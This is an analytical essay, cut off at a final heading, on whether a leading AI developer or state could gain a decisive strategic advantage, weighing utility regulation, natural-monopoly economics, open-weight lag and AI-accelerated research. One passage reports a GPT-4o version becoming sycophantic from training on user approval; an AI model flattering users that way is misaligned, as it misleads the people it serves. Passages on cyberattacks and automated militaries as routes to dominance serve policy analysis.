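# Constraining a first mover that gains a decisive advantage in AI

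## What does it mean to pull decisively ahead in AI?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. To train a model, a computer processes an enormous amount of text, images and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model produces useful output. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. Some developers publish a model's parameters, which makes it an *open-weight model* that anyone can download and run. Others keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet. Developers also use their own models inside the company, whether or not they release them to the public. This is called *internal deployment*.

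A *first mover*, or leader, is the company or state that reaches a level of AI capability before anyone else. Being first may not be worth much, because a *fast follower* may match the frontier some months later at much lower cost, and the leader then has to pull ahead again. But some politicians expect someone to win the race outright. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation by a US congressional commission for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

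How much a win would be worth depends on what the technology can do. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, who wanted a word that did not require a machine to match people at everything. On his more detailed definition a system qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

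- it could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that sets off such a transition;
- it could do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment or more than half of the world's wages;
- it is itself the main driver of the transition, as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon might be.

The literature often uses two related terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people at them. AI can be transformative without being either. A surveillance system that changed the balance of power might have only one customer, so sales are a poor measure of how much a system matters.

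### From a lead to a decisive advantage

A *decisive advantage*, usually called a "decisive strategic advantage" in the literature, is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes an agency that gains a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and then uses its superiority to stop everyone else from catching up. The outcome could be a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Later writers repeat this definition, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who quote it in *Against racing to AGI*.

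A decisive advantage is a very high bar, and how high depends on the state of the rest of the world. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, and dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder can get its way through every kind of power and can stay that dominant for good. By this definition, a country that could defeat every rival this year but none next year would not have a decisive advantage, though it would be strongly tempted to act fast.

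In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024) compares a lead in superintelligence to the US-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition, whose military technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would compress decades of military research enough that a lead of one to three years could create a similar gap, or "mere months" if AI progress sped up fast enough. He also thinks the leader could probably find and disable a rival's nuclear forces before they were used.

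*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) separates these claims. With what it calls subnuclear dominance, a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A strategic monopoly would also upend the nuclear balance and let the holder decide its rivals' fate. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition. By that standard, the Gulf War is weaker evidence than it looks, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition, despite its superiority, drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait but left the Iraqi government in power for another twelve years.

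Researchers disagree about whether anyone could achieve a strategic monopoly. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Patell and Guest see retaliation as the difficulty, because the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from a counter-strike below the level it would find disastrous, and that requires many demanding technical conditions to hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, including the "replacement doctrine", whose proponents expect AI to take over a great deal of human work without giving any single actor the means to prevail over all others.

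The AI researcher Paul Christiano also raised an economic version of the doubt in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He argued that new technologies usually spread because they become more useful as they are used more widely, so the inventor does better by selling than by hoarding. A small group that hoards will do further research more slowly than the rest of the world and lose its lead. To outcompete everyone else, a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity. This estimate is rough, since 10,000 times $1 billion is $10 trillion, only a modest fraction of world output. It also depends on the starting budget. A developer that spends $100 billion reaches the same figure with a hundredfold jump, so Christiano's objection weakens as the leading developers grow.

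### Market leads, capability leads and strategic leads

Most leads fall far short of world domination, and they differ in kind as well as in size. A *market lead* means having more customers and revenue than rivals. A *capability lead* means having a better model than anyone else, perhaps an unreleased one. A *strategic lead* means having power over governments and rivals, who depend on the leader or fear it enough to give way. A decisive advantage is an extreme strategic lead. One kind of lead can help build another, but a company can have one without the others, as the example of an invented company, Larkfield, shows.

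Suppose Larkfield sells the assistant built into most office software and takes 60 per cent of all customer spending on AI. Two competitors have better models, but Larkfield keeps its share because switching is a nuisance and its sales force is good. This is only a market lead. Larkfield's customers may well be overpaying, but the company can't tell governments what to do.

In another version of the example, Larkfield has no customers. Investors fund it to train a model far better than any other, which only its own staff use, mainly for AI research. Its market share is zero, so a competition authority looking for a dominant seller would not find one. Larkfield also has no strategic lead, at least for the moment, because nobody outside depends on the model and the company has not used it against anyone. Grace describes another way for capability to exist without power. Larkfield could license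 copies to thousands of independent buyers. Together, the copies might be worth more than everything the rest of humanity could do, but Larkfield would still lack a decisive advantage because the copies would be working for different people. Grace thinks new technologies usually turn out this way.

A strategic lead can also exist on its own, though this case is stranger. Some years later, rivals might have overtaken Larkfield's model and won most of its customers. Larkfield might still run, for a modest fee, the software that two defence ministries use to command their drones, which neither ministry could replace in less than three years. Larkfield could ask for a great deal during that time, because the ministries would still depend on it even after it had lost the capability lead that made them dependent.

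The leader could also be a state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for either possibility, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that in the extreme almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. Companies and states can also be hard to separate. Patell and Guest point out that a government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent of it, and give the example of a set of US military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Foreign governments may also treat a company's lead as its country's lead, regardless of any contracts. Chinese military researchers did so with Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The distinction still matters a great deal for regulation, because only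 a company has a government above it.

### The appeal of utility regulation

*Public utility law* is the body of rules for suppliers that others depend on and that competition does not discipline. Railways, telephone networks and power companies are the familiar cases, but the field is older and wider. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) also lists grain elevators, wharves, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. No checklist ever settled which businesses belonged, but they tend to provide services that other activities use as inputs, and to face weak competition. Competition may be weak because the market is a *natural monopoly*, which one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. It may also be weak because a network becomes more valuable with each new user, or because changing supplier is costly. Legislators wanted low prices, but also reliable supply, equal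 treatment of similar customers, access for everyone, and some check on the political power of the owners.

AI resembles these businesses closely enough that people with quite different interests now compare them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he sees a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water", though he may be thinking more about charging by use than about regulation. The 2026 proposals in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* include utility-style regulation and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 US law that separated commercial from investment banking.

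The fullest legal case comes from Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the AI supply chain into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and find that a few large firms control much of the layers below applications. They prefer rules set in advance to relying on antitrust law alone, because antitrust addresses abuses case by case, after they occur, and a case can take years in court. But their main subject is a market lead, held by an oligopoly that sells to customers downstream. The same rules might not constrain a company whose lead is in capability or strategic power.

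Five tools recur throughout the history of the field:

- Rate regulation means that a public body sets or caps the prices or the return of a dominant firm. In its traditional form, as American Affairs explains, it comes down to one division: the utility's costs over the volume of service it sells gives the rate that customers pay.
- Mandated access is a legal duty to let rivals or customers use a facility at a regulated or fair price. It usually concerns an *essential facility*, something a dominant firm controls that rivals need and cannot reasonably build for themselves, and it guards against *foreclosure*, which is shutting rivals out by refusing, degrading or overpricing an input they need.
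- Structural separation puts two activities in different companies so that one cannot favour the other. Narechania and Sitaraman's example is the US Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railways from carrying the commodities of any company in which they held a stake.
- A line-of-business restriction bars a dominant firm from entering named markets. Under such a rule a cloud-computing company might rent out its machines but stay out of the market for AI models.
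- A duty to serve obliges a firm to accept all customers who meet its published terms, with limited exceptions, and to keep the service running. The firm can then no longer choose its customers, or threaten one of them by cutting off supply.

Separation and line-of-business restrictions overlap, and Narechania and Sitaraman even define separation as a limit on a firm's lines of business. In practice, separation mostly applies to businesses a firm already has, while line-of-business restrictions mostly apply to those it might want to enter next.

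The test for every tool is which kind of lead it affects, what it needs in order to work, and whether an AI leader would supply what it needs. Each tool needs some of the following: a product with a price, information about the firm, time to act, and an enforcer stronger than the firm. The information required varies with the tool. A regulator who enforces equal treatment has to watch how a firm deals with each customer, or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to complain. Narechania and Sitaraman note that a regulator who enforces a separation only has to see whether the firm is in the forbidden business.

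Rate regulation shows how the test works. It can constrain a market lead, but it needs a price, accounts that the regulator can read, enough time to finish the proceedings before the market changes, and a public body whose orders the firm has to obey. Those conditions could all be met if Larkfield sells office software, even if the firm is unwilling. As a closed laboratory, Larkfield has no price to cap, and it keeps its most valuable product, better AI research, for its own use. The drone software has a price and a contract that an official could read, but the government that would have to give the order cannot run its own armed forces without Larkfield's help.

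## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Governments often let a single railway or power company serve a region, and regulated its prices, because a second set of tracks or wires would have cost a great deal and added little. Scholars disagree about whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly of this kind. Their dispute mixes two questions that can have different answers: whether one developer could supply everyone more cheaply than several, and whether the market will end up with one developer.

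### The cost test

As Noam recounts, the economist William Baumol gave the idea of natural monopoly a formal test in 1977. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition for two firms is

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

and it has to hold however the firms divide the market's output between them. Economists call a cost function with this property *subadditive*. Prices and profits play no part in the test, which concerns only what one firm would spend and what several would spend on the same output.

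AI developers pay a large fixed cost, F, to train a model and a small cost, c, for each query it answers. One firm answering all Q queries in the market would therefore spend roughly C(Q) = F + cQ. Two firms would spend 2F + cQ in total, however they divided the queries, because each has to train its own model. With *n* firms, the total is (n − 1)F higher than with one. Any industry with this cost function passes the test for a natural monopoly, even if F is tiny.

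Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, use round figures based loosely on OpenAI in 2025: $1 billion to train a model such as GPT-5, $5 billion to answer users' queries, and over $10 billion in revenue. One firm would spend $6 billion, and two firms serving the same users would spend $7 billion between them. The second model therefore adds a sixth to the single firm's budget, or a tenth of revenue. They conclude that a fixed cost of this size does not keep competitors out. If prices stayed the same, the $5 billion left after answering queries would pay to train five such models.

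These figures are uncertain. The $1 billion figure is other people's speculation, and the $5 billion figure comes from a July 2024 news report that put OpenAI's combined training and running costs at up to $7 billion. Published training costs also tend to cover only the final training run. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that developers first pay for trial runs to find a design that works.

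Revenue and training costs have both grown since then. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. Training costs have to be extrapolated. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months. At that rate, $1 billion in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, would become $4 billion by December 2026. The second row of the table uses these numbers and assumes that running costs still take half of revenue. The third row makes the fixed cost five times larger, in case trial runs and research staff cost that much more than the final run.

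| | Training | Running | Revenue | One firm spends | Two firms spend | Extra cost of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Goldstein and Salib's figures | $1bn | $5bn | $10bn | $6bn | $7bn | 17% |
| Late 2026, extrapolated | $4bn | $32.5bn | $65bn | $36.5bn | $40.5bn | 11% |
| Late 2026, larger fixed cost | $20bn | $32.5bn | $65bn | $52.5bn | $72.5bn | 38% |

All three rows pass Baumol's test, but the money left after running costs would pay for eight developers in the second row and not quite two in the third. These calculations treat Anthropic's revenue as the whole market's, as Goldstein and Salib did with OpenAI's, so they overstate the burden of duplication. Even so, the number of developers the market can support depends heavily on a fixed cost that outsiders can only guess at.

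### The case for a single supplier

The argument that AI tends towards monopoly predates the chatbot boom. Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, reasoned that each extra query spreads the cost of training over more uses, so the average cost keeps falling. He added that the first application in a market collects data from real users before any competitor can. But he conceded that software costs little to develop compared with a power plant and a grid, so competition between software firms wastes less than competition between utilities.

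Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, applied this reasoning to large general-purpose models when OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. They added economies of scope, because the same model, with small changes, can plan a holiday or find errors in computer code, which makes one general model cheaper than many specialised ones. In a footnote, they accepted that a single producer would be efficient, because several large models for the same tasks duplicate costs, although it would also gain a lot of market power. They expected a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition behind it.

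A year later the lead had gone. When Korinek and Vipra revised their paper in November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. On a popular leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers, the top model had only about a 55 per cent chance of beating the second. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

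This may not be strong evidence against natural monopoly, because we would expect fierce price competition in a natural monopoly too, before some of the competitors give up. Korinek and Vipra describe the pricing as close to *Bertrand competition*, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of one more unit, leaving nothing to pay for F. Goldstein and Salib themselves give the example of two ping-pong ball factories, which would drive the price so low that neither could recover the cost of its building. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms went through years of entry and losses in the early 2000s, followed by a shake-out that left one or a few survivors.

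Whether AI goes the same way depends on whether training costs grow faster than demand. As models become more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year, and Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether the market would grow faster than that. In the table, revenue rose from $10 billion to $65 billion while the cost of a final training run rose from $1 billion to $4 billion. These figures suggest that demand is growing faster, but they are crude, and they compare OpenAI's revenue with Anthropic's. Demand may not keep growing faster. In a scenario that Goldstein and Salib sketch for 2045, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only about 1 per cent of it as profit, because competition holds prices close to running costs. If training had to come out of that 1 per cent, each company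 could spend $100 billion a year on it, but Korinek and Vipra note that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar models by the end of this decade.

High fixed costs don't always lead to monopoly. Lawrence, then policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, gives the example of American mobile telephony in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile all survive, even though each pays for a network that partly duplicates the others'. Lawrence attributes the regular upgrades customers get to competition between the three companies rather than to a duty to share one network. Customers may therefore be better off than they would be with a single shared network, even if they pay for some duplication.

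The answer also depends on which market is meant. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a 2024 study by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk for the research organisation RAND, looks only at pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, and adapts general criteria for natural monopoly to the way developers produce them. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* also covers the developers' suppliers, where concentration is much greater. Nvidia designs 80 to 95 per cent of the graphics chips used for AI. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and Samsung is the only other firm able to produce chips so small and powerful. Both need machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, for up to $200 million each. Three companies dominate cloud computing. Open-weight models cannot remove these bottlenecks, because a business that downloads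 a free model still needs chips to run it. Goldstein and Salib leave these supplier markets out of their argument but agree that they look more concentrated than the market for models.

### Why followers can catch up cheaply

Goldstein and Salib's main objection is that only frontier models are expensive to develop. They give two reasons. First, better methods roughly halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability every eight months. Second, capability rises slowly with computing power, following a power law, so a developer that accepts a slightly worse model can spend much less. If, for illustration, a model's error rate were inversely proportional to the tenth root of the computing power used to train it, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error rate only 26 per cent higher.

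Goldstein and Salib ask the reader to imagine that the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century. Three years after the first line opened, a competitor could have built another for less than a twentieth of the price. Something similar happened with GPT-4, which cost OpenAI over $100 million to train. In late 2024, about 21 months after its release, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a much better model, V3, and put its training cost at just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research that made the low cost possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

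Better methods cannot explain all of this saving, especially for a follower close behind. If they halve the computing power needed every eight months, a company three months behind the leader would save only 23 per cent. Actual followers seem to save far more. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, the Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Moonshot released it less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index, against GPT-5's 150. The eight-month trend would account for a saving of about 40 per cent over that period, but the apparent saving is 91 per cent. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but the difference is too large for a modest error to explain. Some followers spend less partly because they learn directly from a model that another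 company has already paid to develop. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early open model whose developers trained it on the outputs of a closed one.

### Does cheap following refute natural monopoly?

A lower fixed cost for followers does not stop frontier AI from being a natural monopoly in Baumol's sense. If a follower pays a smaller fixed cost, f, instead of F, two firms together spend F + f + cQ, which is still more than one firm would spend. If F is $1 billion and f is one eleventh of that, the second firm adds about $90 million to a bill of $6 billion, or 1.5 per cent. Goldstein and Salib concede that the new investment would "in some sense be deadweight loss". They show that duplication is cheap compared with demand, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title.

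To refute the claim that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would have to show that running costs rise steeply when one company serves everyone. Their factory example offers a possible reason, since a factory might reach its capacity, and a second firm could then build another as cheaply as the first firm could. A trained model has no such limit, because its owner can copy the parameters to another data centre for almost nothing. For their argument to work on their figures, a single supplier would have to spend $1 billion more on running costs than two suppliers sharing the same work. A chip shortage would not create that difference, because two companies would need just as many chips between them. A single company might become so large and badly run that it wasted $1 billion, but Goldstein and Salib don't make that argument.

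They also argue that the products differ. Some users like the way Claude writes, others prefer ChatGPT, and some will pay for both. This makes it less likely that one company will win every customer, but the market could still be a natural monopoly if one firm could make all the products at a lower total cost than several firms could. The economies of scope that Vipra and Korinek describe suggest that one firm could, since a developer can train one model and then adapt it to different tastes.

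For policy, the ratio of fixed costs to demand matters more than whether an industry passes the formal test, and here Goldstein and Salib have the stronger argument. A government that licensed only one AI developer to save 1.5 per cent, or even 17 per cent, would give up a lot, because experts disagree about how to improve AI and several companies trying different approaches will probably learn more than one would. Goldstein and Salib base their objection to price regulation on this. Their case is weaker if fixed costs are closer to those in the table's third row, or if followers can no longer learn from leaders.

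Followers also take only part of a leader's business. Goldstein and Salib accept that a leader can charge monopoly prices for tasks that its model can do and no open-weight model can. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, finds that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". It counts only four substantial providers of closed models. A laboratory that needs the best available scientific reasoning this month may have two or three models to choose from, compared with dozens for a law firm that wants contracts summarised.

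### User data and network effects

A *network effect* can also leave a market with one supplier, because customers prefer to be where the other customers are. A social network with n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so ten times the members means about a hundred times the connections. This growth is quadratic, though Goldstein and Salib call it exponential. A chatbot user, by contrast, gains almost nothing directly when another person signs up.

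AI's possible network effect comes from data. Narechania and Lawrence both describe a loop in which a popular model collects more conversations, its developer uses them to improve it, and the improvement attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think that newer training methods have largely broken this loop. In *reinforcement learning*, a developer gives a model problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics questions. The model makes many attempts at each, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. The scarce inputs are good problems and well-built virtual environments to practise in, and engineers can create both without users. User data can even make a model worse. In 2025 OpenAI found that a version of GPT-4o had become sycophantic, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to too much training on what users liked.

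Korinek and Vipra also think that user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the value of additional data falls quickly enough. A company with few users then learns more from its next million conversations than a company that already has billions of them. Korinek and Vipra worry more about habit, since people tend to stay with the chatbot they know.

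User data may become important again. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could run reinforcement learning continuously on feedback from their users, and calls this the first clear technical area in which they could dominate open-weight models. The advantage would be hard to copy, because a developer that gives away its parameters does not see most conversations with its model. Goldstein and Salib allow for something similar in physical trades, where a model might have to learn an electrician's job by directing a person's hands over video, but they doubt that the amount of data, rather than the quality of the training, would hold developers back. That prediction was reasonable given how developers trained models in 2025, but training methods keep changing.

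### How far behind are the followers now?

Testers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models by how much earlier a closed model reached the score that an open-weight model has just achieved. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months in an earlier estimate and by four months between January and May 2026. The later gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A September 2026 report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind American ones and found them far cheaper to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

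The most recent estimates of the lag are a little smaller for the best follower. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the Moonshot model 55 points in October, which placed it fourth among 215 models. Song (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Is 2.8 Times Cheaper per Task than Opus 5.5*, reported that this was two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also slower than the average model and used far more words.

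Such rankings may understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong around spring 2026, used 17 sets of test questions. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, probably because some developers train for the public tests, deliberately or not. A buyer with unusual work may therefore face a gap about twice as long as the one on public tests.

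Whether the gap is growing or shrinking also depends on the measure. The LessWrong analysis found the smallest gap around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found the widest gap, nearly ten months, just one month earlier. It used Artificial Analysis's scores up to June 2026, and found a lag of only two to three and a half months since open-weight developers began to release models close behind the frontier. Both analyses, like all the other figures here, cover only models that developers have released. A company may use a better model internally for months before its competitors can test it, and if that model speeds up the company's own research, competitors could be much more than 93 days behind.

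## When would rivals stop catching up?

A decisive advantage depends on how fast the leader pulls away and what it does before rivals reach the same level, not on the cost of serving customers. A water company is usually a natural monopoly, and it can stay one for a century without gaining power over the government. A market with five AI developers and thin profits could still produce a decisive leader if one began to improve its models much faster than the rest. A follower who is three months behind today may fall further behind, and even a three-month gap may not always be small.

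### From a delay to a gap

The worry is that a feedback loop could stop rivals from catching up. AI developers employ researchers to find better training methods, which produce better models. Once models can do much of this research themselves, each improvement also lets the developer do more research, which speeds up the next improvement. Amadori and colleagues describe this as the first step in the "dominance doctrine", whose proponents expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power. On this view, even a small lead when the loop starts would keep growing.

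A loop like this can also fail to sustain itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier. It must have saved some time for the engineers designing the next copier, but it did not set off an explosion in copier technology. Automated AI researchers might double the performance of the next generation, which might then improve on its own successor by only a factor of 1.5, and so on, so that progress speeds up briefly and then slows. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance, many times over. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several areas of software where this generally held, and they put the odds of a self-sustaining loop at roughly even.

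If capability doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *m* months ahead is 2^(*m*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. The same delay therefore means very different gaps at different speeds:

| Capability doubles every | Gap with a 3-month lag | Gap with a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

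The eight-month row matches the past trend in training methods, so the table measures gaps in computing power. A leader 64 times ahead can do with one chip what the follower needs 64 chips to do. This doesn't make the leader's model 64 times as clever. If error rates fall with the tenth root of computing power, as in the earlier illustration, the follower's error rate would be only 52 per cent higher. That difference could still matter a great deal on long tasks. A model that fails at 1 per cent of steps finishes a 200-step task about 13 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for one that fails at 1.5 per cent of steps.

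The table also assumes that the follower speeds up in the same way as the leader, only later. The delay itself grows if the follower can't do this because the loop depends on models that only the leader has. Suppose a leader doubles its pace while a follower three months behind continues at the old pace. After a year, the follower is seven and a half months behind.

The gap can instead close if the leader reaches a limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect any software loop to level off eventually, though perhaps far above present capabilities. A follower on the same path would then reach the same limit a few months later. The leader would have only those few months to make its advantage permanent, so how it uses the lead matters as much as the size of the lead.

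### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The strongest public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

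The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Outsiders also can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. Progress can also speed up without automated research. Epoch AI found that progress has accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

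Even so, doubling the overall pace of progress would require Anthropic's researchers to work about ten times as fast, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Part of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which did not speed up, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate at which researchers find better methods rises only with the square root of their labour, so they would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, though METR warned that such figures are unreliable, according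 to the Chinese news site Ifeng's *AI Is Accelerating Its Own Development* (2026).

The same model suggests that monthly doubling, the bottom row of the table, is still a long way off. If methods now improve two to three times as fast as before, the doubling time has fallen from eight months to between 2.7 and four months, and a six-month lag now means a gap of a factor of 2.8 to 4.8, up from 1.7. To double every month, methods would have to improve eight times as fast as they originally did. Without extra chips for experiments, researchers would have to work 64 times as fast, and faster still as ideas became harder to find.

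Other measures of researchers' productivity mostly point to smaller gains than Cotra's:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company was adding by May 2026, and that a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies a researcher speed-up of more than two, though not of eight. Some of his colleagues disagree.
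- In a May survey by METR (2026), participants typically said that AI tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. People use AI to build things, such as an interactive dashboard, that they would not otherwise have thought worth the time.
- METR (2026) also compared people and AI agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents were better value only for budgets of up to about $3,000. Beyond that, human researchers achieved more for the money, which suggests that the agents' returns diminished quickly.

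OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by August its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to become the main constraints. METR also found that AI could not yet contribute fully autonomously to the most critical stages of training.

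Forecasters have nevertheless tended to underestimate how much AI progress would speed up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd doubted a survey in which Anthropic staff said a new model made them four times as productive. He cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who put the figure at 1.6. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt also expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate is well above that range, and it saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year.

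It is less clear that the leader is pulling ahead of its rivals. In December 2026, the best open-weight model was still only about three months behind the best released models. If Anthropic had doubled its pace and its followers had not, we would expect that lag to have grown considerably. Either the followers have sped up too, perhaps by using AI in their own research, or the leaders are not releasing their best models.

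### Turning a lead into power

A better model gives its owner power only if the owner can use it to affect other people. Cyber operations are probably the fastest way, because they need no factories. According to Amadori and colleagues, proponents of the dominance doctrine expect AI to make possible attacks that could disable a rival's ability to retaliate. This is already a practical concern. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have reached "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's safety framework.

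Military hardware would take longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal, beetle-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, but someone would still have to manufacture billions of them. New power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, not counting permits. The fastest example MacAskill and Moorhouse give, Tesla's Shanghai factory, took ten months.

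Robots might eventually shorten this. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, needs $25,000 a year in upkeep, and works enough hours to replace five employees who each earn $50,000. It would pay for itself in less than six months, and its owner could spend the proceeds on more robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such growth could let a company at the technological frontier build an automated military force from scratch. That would require robots far better than the clumsy ones they describe, so this seems a much slower route than hacking.

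A leader could also use its temporary advantage to buy things that remain scarce after rivals catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention rare earths, materials for making chips, and land suitable for power plants, which a leader might secure before others recognised their importance. The leader could file enormous numbers of patents or influence the rules that later entrants would have to follow. Larkfield, the invented laboratory from earlier, could do much of this with money and good forecasts, without using military force.

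The leading developers are already acquiring the money to buy large amounts of land and electricity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026, though that is still small next to the budgets of the largest governments. A regulator would at least have a chance of noticing large purchases, because they involve contracts and planning applications, whereas a cyberattack might leave no clear evidence until after it had succeeded.

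### Why a lead might not be decisive

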